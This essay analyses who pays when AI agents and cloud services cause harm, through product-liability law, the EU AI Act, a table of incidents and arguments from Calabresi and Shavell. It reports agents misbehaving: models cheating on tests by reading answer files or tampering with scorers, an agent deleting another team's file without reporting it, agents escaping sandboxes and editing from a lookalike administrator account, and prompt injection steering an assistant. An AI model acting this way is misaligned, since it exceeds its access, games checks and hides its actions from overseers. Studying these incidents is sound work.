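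In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Google remained a defendant, partly because the complaint plausibly alleged that it made a component of the app.

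In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide in those cases whether the app was defective. In November 2025, Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, made similar claims against OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Other families sued that November. OpenAI denies causing the death and has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT in ways its terms forbid. It added parental controls in September 2025. CSIS listed the Raines' suit as continuing in 2026, and there seems to be no verdict in any of the cases against OpenAI.

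OpenAI's argument about misuse resembles a cloud provider's argument about settings, but it is weaker against a defective product claim. Courts generally expect makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and one common test is whether a safer design was practical. A jury can therefore consider the choice of defaults, which the shared responsibility model leaves out. Such claims would not help the shop, however, because American product liability law generally does not cover purely financial losses.

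### The EU's new law on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the incidents of the past two years. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law.

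Only individuals can claim, though an insurer that has compensated someone can take over that person's claim. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Proving a defect inside a model would be very hard for most people, so the Directive eases the burden in several ways:

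1. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

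The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability, so a clause like the twelve-month cap would not limit an injured person's claim. It also cannot pay less because an outsider contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a weakness in the software. This rule could matter a great deal if a prompt injection caused an agent to erase somebody's family photographs.

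The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, which could include a model provider. An importer can be liable if the maker is outside the EU. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a maker's liability. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity.

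Most of the losses in earlier cases would still fall outside the Directive. PocketOS is a company and lost business data, and the surprise bills for Gemini were financial losses. A leak that exposes data without destroying it counts only if it causes one of the listed harms, such as a medically recognised illness. Discrimination of the kind Mobley alleges is not on the list. The EU had planned a second directive to help victims of AI sue over a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

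It is also unclear whether the Directive covers harm from what a chatbot writes. Its preamble excludes information itself, including the content of files like e-books, but treats software as a product. A court will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is information or a malfunction, much as Judge Conway separated an app's design from the ideas it conveys. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law quoted by CSIS, expects little from the reform because, he argues, it keeps the limits that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. The new rules on evidence are still an improvement for people with physical injuries, who would otherwise have no way to look inside the product.

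### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act deals with duties before anything goes wrong, and regulators rather than victims enforce it. It divides the work among the companies that make a model, those that turn it into a system, and those that use the system. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants. Suppose the shop buys a finished hiring tool:

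| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the model | Document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and respect copyright; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
| Provider of the system | The company that sells the hiring tool | Manage risks, check data for bias, make human oversight possible, meet standards for accuracy and security, and assess the tool before selling it |
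| Deployer | The shop | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it |

This division is fairer than the one in the standard contracts. The shop must still supervise the tool, but the seller must design it so that a person can understand its results and override them. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer decides whether output needs human review, and the clause doesn't require the provider to make that review practical.

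The model providers' duties have applied since August 2025. CSIS reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems like the hiring tool and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. European data protection and discrimination law already applies to the shop's hiring, but the high-risk rules' detailed division of work will not apply until December 2027.

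A deployer can become a provider in three ways. It may put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, modify one substantially, or use an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose its maker did not intend. The third is the easiest to do by accident. If the shop's manager pastes CVs into a general-purpose assistant and asks it to rank the candidates, the shop may take on all the provider's duties for that use. A shop that builds its own hiring tool on a hosted model is a provider from the start, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that build a system and put it into service for their own use under their own name.

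Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses a lot of computing power, as a rule more than a third of what the original training used. A shop's ordinary customisation would use far less.

When a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider loses that role but normally has to cooperate and give the new provider the information it needs. The original provider doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly stated in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore use its terms to shift much of the work to the customer, and a customer that never read the restriction would have to produce the technical documentation for a system it did not build.

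## Which cloud patterns recur with AI, and which assumptions fail

The table below answers the five questions for the main cases since 2016. A dash means there seems to be no public record of a penalty, payment or change. The last column gives the time from the incident, or from the first report or lawsuit, until a safer setting became the default for new customers.

| Case | Named as the cause | Penalised | Paid | Responsible by contract | Changed product or practice | Years to a safer default |
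|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's access key, 2016 | Uber | Uber | Uber, $148 million | Uber | GitHub and Uber | About 7 |
| Verizon and NICE, 2017 | Both | – | – | NICE | Amazon | About 6 |
| SkyMed, 2019 | SkyMed | SkyMed | – | SkyMed | SkyMed | – |
| Capital One, 2019 | The bank; Amazon too, according to two senators | The bank, $80 million | The bank, $190 million | The bank | Amazon and the bank | About 5 |
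| Power Apps, 2021 | Microsoft and its customers | – | – | The customers | Microsoft | Under 1 |
| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | Microsoft | – | – | Microsoft | Microsoft | About 1, for logs |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Its customers and Snowflake | Not Snowflake | Three customers, $41.5 million | The customers | Snowflake | About half |
| Gemini keys, 2025–26 | Google | – | Customers, with some bills corrected | The customers | Google | Under 1 |
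| DeepSeek and Moltbook databases, 2025–26 | Each company | – | – | Each company | Each company | – |
| Replit, 2025 | Replit | – | Replit, a refund | Never tested | Replit | Days |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft | – | – | Microsoft | Microsoft | Under 1 |
| Amazon's Kiro, 2025 | Kiro in the press; an engineer, according to Amazon | – | – | Amazon on both sides | Amazon | – |
| Model Context Protocol, 2026 | Anthropic, according to OX | – | – | Developers | Some developers | Anthropic declined |
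| PocketOS, 2026 | Cursor and Railway | – | – | Never tested | Railway | Under 1 |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No contract with the victims | OpenAI | Weeks |
| Anthropic's test agents, 2026 | Anthropic | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No contract with the victims | Anthropic | Weeks |
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | Air Canada | – | Air Canada, C$812 | Not public | – | – |
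| Workday's screening tools, 2023 | Workday | – | Undecided | Employers, according to Workday | – | – |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Character.AI and Google | – | Both, undisclosed | Never tested | Character.AI | About 1 |

### Who paid and who changed the product

The first eight rows are cloud cases. Large settlements followed three of them, each paid by the organisation that had collected the data. No cloud provider seems to have paid anything beyond corrected bills. But in every case except SkyMed, a supplier later changed a product that had made the mistake easy to make or hard to detect.

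Most of these suppliers changed their products without admitting fault. Amazon replaced its metadata service while calling the old version "fully secure". Microsoft did accept responsibility for the theft of its own key.

A penalty is also weaker evidence of fault than it seems. According to American Banker's *Capital One to pay $80M in connection with massive data breach* (2020), Capital One paid without admitting or denying the regulator's allegations. It settled with the Federal Reserve at the same time and kept moving its systems to the cloud.

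No civil court has decided whether a cloud provider in these cases was careless. The only civil decision on the merits in the table came from a small-claims tribunal, in a dispute over an airline ticket. Criminal courts have decided cases, but those were against hackers and, at Uber, a security chief who hid a breach.

The AI cases fit "the customer pays" less well, because Replit, Character.AI and Google all paid something as suppliers. A rule that fits both the cloud and AI cases better is that the company the injured people dealt with pays. In the cloud cases, this was nearly always the provider's customer, because few people have an account with a provider like Snowflake. AI companies often sell directly to the public, which puts them in the same position as Capital One.

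AI companies also seem to change defaults faster than cloud providers did, but the difference may have little to do with AI. The slow cases all date from before 2020, and cloud providers took about a year or less in each case since 2021. The AI products were also young, so a new default could break few existing programs.

### What the AI cases repeat

Wide permissions caused much of the damage at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, as they had at Capital One. Users' complaints often involve them too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A model labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access. Like Cyera's count of damage done by agents, these reports cannot show how often agents fail.

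Leaked credentials recur with AI, but an unsecured key is now a danger even on a computer that no intruder reaches. In 2016 a stranger had to find Uber's key, whereas at PocketOS the customer's own agent found the token.

Unsafe defaults also recur, at Replit and in Anthropic's protocol. Microsoft eventually stopped calling such behaviour intended in Power Apps, and Google did the same with Gemini keys, but Anthropic has so far continued to call its protocol's behaviour intended.

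Victims of AI incidents, like victims of cloud breaches, depend on records that somebody else holds. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. OpenAI announced this in early September 2026 but had apparently known for many months. Microsoft's customers also had to wait to learn that its explanation of the stolen key was unproven.

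These resemblances support the familiar advice to limit permissions and keep good logs, but they do not show that blaming the customer makes as much sense for AI as it does for cloud. That practice rests on five assumptions, which hold fairly well for a storage bucket and much less well for an AI agent.

### Is there a correct setting?

Someone who left a cloud storage bucket open could have closed it, and it would have stayed closed. Permissions can limit an AI agent's access just as firmly, but no setting controls its behaviour as reliably. The closest equivalent is a written instruction, which the agent may not follow.

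*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well instructions prevent cheating. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With no rule against cheating, models cheated in 37.1% of their apparent successes, either by searching the internet for published solutions or by reading the answer from the files that ran the test. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

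Dreadnode then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and in a stricter version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Its measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, and a customer who leaves out such an instruction is skipping an easy precaution. But eight models still cheated under the strictest wording, and four cheated more than before. Each model appears to have run each exercise only once, so its rate rests on 23 runs. The four increases could therefore be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for eight models still cheating.

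The choice of model is also a kind of setting, but no model is best at everything. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least, but that Google's newest models were among the strongest on its test of hidden instructions in documents (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

### Does the same setting give the same behaviour?

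Unlike cloud customers who choose the same bucket settings, customers who give their agents identical permissions may not get the same protection if the agents run on different models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

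Suppose two companies give their agents the same permissions and the same 1,000 tasks, each with the average risk that Gray Swan measured. The company using GPT-6.2 Astra should expect about 8 runs with cheating, and the one using Grok 4.7 about 509. An auditor who compared only the companies' settings would miss this difference.

The lower rate is still not zero. If p is the chance of cheating in one run, the chance of at least one case in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.008 and n = 100:

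1. The chance that one run is clean is 0.992.
2. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%.
3. The chance of at least one case of cheating is therefore about 55%.

The chance of at least one case of cheating passes one half at the 87th run. For the company using Grok 4.7, at least one case is almost certain within ten runs. A company that runs agents all day should plan for cheating with either model.

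The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Results depend heavily on who checks them. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of the same set of exercises that found cheating in 0.3% of records, or in 3.4% of successful runs, though those audits partly covered other models.

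Cheating is also a much wider category than a data breach. An agent that edits a failing test so that it passes has cheated without leaking any records. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it, which did real damage but exposed no data. For a breach, the agent also needs access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. Of the complaints collected by Reward Hacking in the Wild, 78.8% are labeled as negligible or minor harm and 3.4% as severe harm.

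The 55% figure also assumes that runs are independent, but real runs may not be. An average of 0.8% could mean cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in no runs of the other 24. A shop whose work resembled that scenario would then expect about 200 cases in 1,000 runs, while other shops would expect none. A shop cannot tell from the average which group it is in.

Agents can also affect one another. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Faisal. Newsroom America, an automated news site and a weak source, reports Harvard-affiliated research in which 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. If even roughly similar results hold up, a company could run agents for months without trouble and then have dozens of cases of rule-breaking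 in a week.

### Does the product stay the same?

Holding customers responsible for a choice is fairer when the provider does not later change what that choice means. Amazon changed its bucket defaults without changing the meaning of earlier choices, but Google changed what old Maps keys could do when it let them work for Gemini.

AI providers routinely replace their models. Customers can often stay on one version for a while, but providers eventually retire it, and the next one may behave differently under the same permissions. On Gray Swan's cheating test, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor scored 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%.

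Those changes were improvements, but newer models are not reliably safer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and another model simulated the outside world, so the result reflects the model's tendencies rather than what an ordinary customer would see.

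CyberScoop reported that AISI's researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspected the training methods instead. Customers can't see how a provider trained a model, so they have no simple way to predict whether it will cheat. Even if they test an agent thoroughly, they learn little about later versions.

### Do logs show why something happened?

Investigators can usually answer the question that matters for blame from a cloud system's logs. If the logs show that a stranger used a valid key from an unknown address, investigators don't also have to explain the key's behavior. Microsoft's customers suffered in 2023 because they lacked logs, not because the logs were hard to interpret.

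An agent's records contain more than cloud records do, often including the reasoning the model wrote before each command, but they may explain less. In 2026 AISI disclosed that an agent in one of its security tests had acted on the real internet. AISI had not told the models to stay off it. AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic also withdrew strong claims about what its models had believed during their break-ins.

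Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. CyberScoop reports that models failed to acknowledge cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases for overreach and for deception (steps that hid what the agent had done), and found elements of both in 25. On the German wiki, agents made some edits from an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's but contained one Cyrillic letter, so someone skimming the log would have blamed the administrator.

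Still, a court can often decide who is to blame without knowing why a model wrote a command. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) sets out two tests for blame based on negligence: whether a party caused the damage, and whether it should have foreseen and avoided the consequence. Neither requires reconstructing the agent's reasons. The gap in the records matters most when a company wants to shift the blame by claiming that the agent misunderstood a clear instruction or that the customer's wording misled it.

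### Does a new default end the problem?

In the cloud, a new default mostly works for new customers, and the problem is older systems. When AWS announced its plans for the second version of the metadata service, it pointed customers to a counter that shows whether any of their machines still use the first version.

An agent can take another route to the same result. Under Dreadnode's strictest instructions, cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of the company's first repair. The first repair in each case did not change the agents' tendency to look for workarounds.

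Defaults that limit the damage, such as Railway's delay on deletions or a spending cap, should stay effective longer than defaults that block one path to it. A written rule or a list of forbidden commands protects only against the paths its author thought of.

### Who can avoid a loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that when several parties could have prevented a loss, the one able to avoid it most cheaply should bear it. That party will then prevent accidents when prevention costs less than the accidents would.

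Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers. Each year 20 of them lose a database to a mistaken deletion, at an average cost of $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. The host could prevent this with a deletion delay that costs $200,000 a year. Or every customer could pay $300 a year for separate backups, for a total of $3 million.

If the customers bear the losses, each faces an expected loss of $100 a year and sensibly refuses to spend $300 to prevent it. The host loses nothing when a customer's data disappears, so it may not build the delay, and the $1 million of losses would then continue even though $200,000 would stop them. If the host bears the losses, it builds the delay because that costs less than the losses.

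Calabresi's rule gives the opposite result for the mispriced coats in the earlier example. The shop bears that loss because it could have set a minimum price in a few minutes.

| What went wrong | Who could probably have avoided it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| A forgotten database (SkyMed) | The customer, which alone knows what data it needs to keep |
| A setting that careful customers misread (Power Apps) | The provider, with one change for everyone |
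| No way to require a second login check (Snowflake, until July 2024) | The provider |
| A token whose reach the customer cannot see (PocketOS) | The host that designed the token |
| A stranger's email that steers an assistant (EchoLeak) | The maker of the assistant |
| A model that often cheats on ordinary tasks | The model provider, since customers cannot retrain it |
| An agent with knowing access to the only copy of something | The customer, with a backup |

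The rule is harder to apply than this list suggests. Courts rarely know what a precaution would have cost a company, and which party has the cheapest precaution changes as people learn about a risk. After a year of publicised deletions by AI agents, that party may now more often be the customer. Two parties may also each have had a cheap precaution available, as at Capital One.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would put responsibility almost entirely downstream of the model provider. He starts from the premise that no party can make promises on behalf of another. Whoever receives a service can refuse it, so the program that wraps the model is responsible for acting on the model's reply, its owner is ultimately responsible for the program, and the end user is responsible for using the whole chain. He writes that trying to blame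 the provider is "bound to end in frustration and conflict".

This traces decisions clearly and describes the standard contracts fairly well. But the freedom to refuse an answer helps only someone who can tell the answer is bad, and the employee who asked Copilot a question had no chance to refuse the hidden email. Burgess accepts that providers remain responsible for serious bugs, that negligence could shift the balance of responsibility, and that most complicated cases will end in compromise. These exceptions bring his position closer to Calabresi's than it first appears.

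### Care, and the number of runs

Calabresi's rule can hide a distinction that the economist Steven Shavell drew in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver can reduce accidents by driving carefully and by driving less. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite that care, and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to make another trip. Under strict liability, the driver pays for accidents regardless of care, and so considers both how carefully and how much to drive.

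This distinction applies closely to agents. Suppose that one cheating run in a hundred costs somebody $5,000. The expected loss per run is 40 cents for a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and about $25 for one that cheats in 50.9%. If the provider is liable only when it fails to take reasonable care, the price includes neither amount. A careful provider can sell a million runs of the first model, about 8,000 of which would involve cheating, and owe nothing. If the provider pays for every loss, the price rises by the expected loss, and customers can see which model is more dangerous.

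Under strict liability, a customer who knows that the provider will pay has less reason to keep backups or limit an agent's access. Reducing the payment when the customer was careless solves part of this problem, but it still gives the customer little reason to run fewer agents. Shavell found that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amounts of care and activity.

He also noted that liability matters less when the people at risk are the seller's own customers and know how risky each product is, since they can buy the safer one. Gray Swan's tracker makes such knowledge a little more realistic for companies choosing an agent, but it doesn't help outsiders such as Hugging Face, which never chose OpenAI's agents and could not have negotiated a discount for the risk. The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to people outside the contract.

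*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a user who lets an agent work inside an online account. If the user alone decides, the agent's provider invests too little in safety, because part of the harm falls on the website and on other people. If the website alone decides, it can block useful agents to protect its business, and users and providers invest too little in agents.

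Zhang and Xu propose a middle course in which a website must admit agents that meet checkable standards, such as clear authorisation, an audit trail and limits on how much data they take, but may refuse the rest. Their simulations show lower losses than under either extreme, but the numbers are illustrative and do not estimate losses in any real dispute. Such a scheme would also need standards that measure behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability tests, so a ban on all cheating would probably exclude every agent.

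### Do tight permissions settle the matter?

The strongest counterargument is that an agent's behaviour matters less if it cannot reach anything valuable. A model that cheats in half its runs can do little harm with a read-only copy of public data. On this view, the old division of responsibility still works because customers control access. Much of this is right, as the deletions at Replit and PocketOS showed, and narrowing permissions is far more practical than waiting for a model that never cheats.

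Expected harm is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the average harm per incident. The model determines the rate, and permissions reduce the average harm. The model with the 50.9% rate cheats about 64 times as often as the one with the 0.8% rate, so a customer using it would have to cut the average harm by a factor of about 64 to be equally safe. That may be possible for a tool that sorts photographs, but it is hard for one that manages live systems.

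Some harm also happens within the permissions a task requires. The agent that deleted another team's file was supposed to delete files, and Copilot needed to read email, so settings tight enough to prevent the harm would also have prevented the work.

Permissions also depend on what the supplier offers, as PocketOS found with Railway's tokens. They limit an agent only if the barrier enforcing them holds, and OpenAI's agents reached far more than they were meant to. Few customers run models with their safeguards off, so the OpenAI case is a weaker warning for ordinary companies than for laboratories.

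Customers should therefore still answer for access beyond what the task needs, but permissions cannot settle who answers for the rest.

### Five predictions

These predictions are based on the table and the two economic arguments. They are guesses from a few famous cases, and the first is the most likely to be right.

1. When the company that deploys an agent and the company that trained the model are different, the deployer will pay more. Injured people know the deployer, and its contract with the model provider caps what it can recover. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2029, model providers have paid the larger share in at least a third of such settlements and judgments with published terms. Copyright cases don't count, because providers already promise to cover them.

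2. Suppliers will introduce safer defaults within a year of a well-publicised agent failure, without admitting fault. Most agent products run on their makers' servers, so one repair reaches everybody. If fewer than half of the widely reported failures of 2027 have led to a new default twelve months later, this is wrong. Software that customers install themselves is the likeliest place for it to fail, as with Anthropic's protocol.

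3. No American court will decide before the end of 2028 whether a model provider was negligent because an agent did something nobody had asked for. The Snowflake cases were still at the stage of exchanging evidence two years after they began, and settlements usually come first. A single ruling on the full evidence would refute this, whichever side won.

4. Plaintiffs or regulators will use published rates of misbehaviour to argue that a loss was foreseeable. A company that chose a model with a known 50% cheating rate will struggle to call the result a surprise, and so will the company that sold it. The prediction fails if no public complaint or official order over an agent's actions has cited such a rate by the end of 2028.

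5. The best models' cheating rates will fall while the number of incidents rises, because people will run far more agents. At 0.8%, a company that goes from 1,000 runs a month to 20,000 would need a rate of 0.04% merely to stay at eight cases. If METR or another body that keeps a steady count records fewer serious incidents in 2028 than in 2026, although the use of agents has grown, then better models and tighter permissions have outpaced the growth in use.
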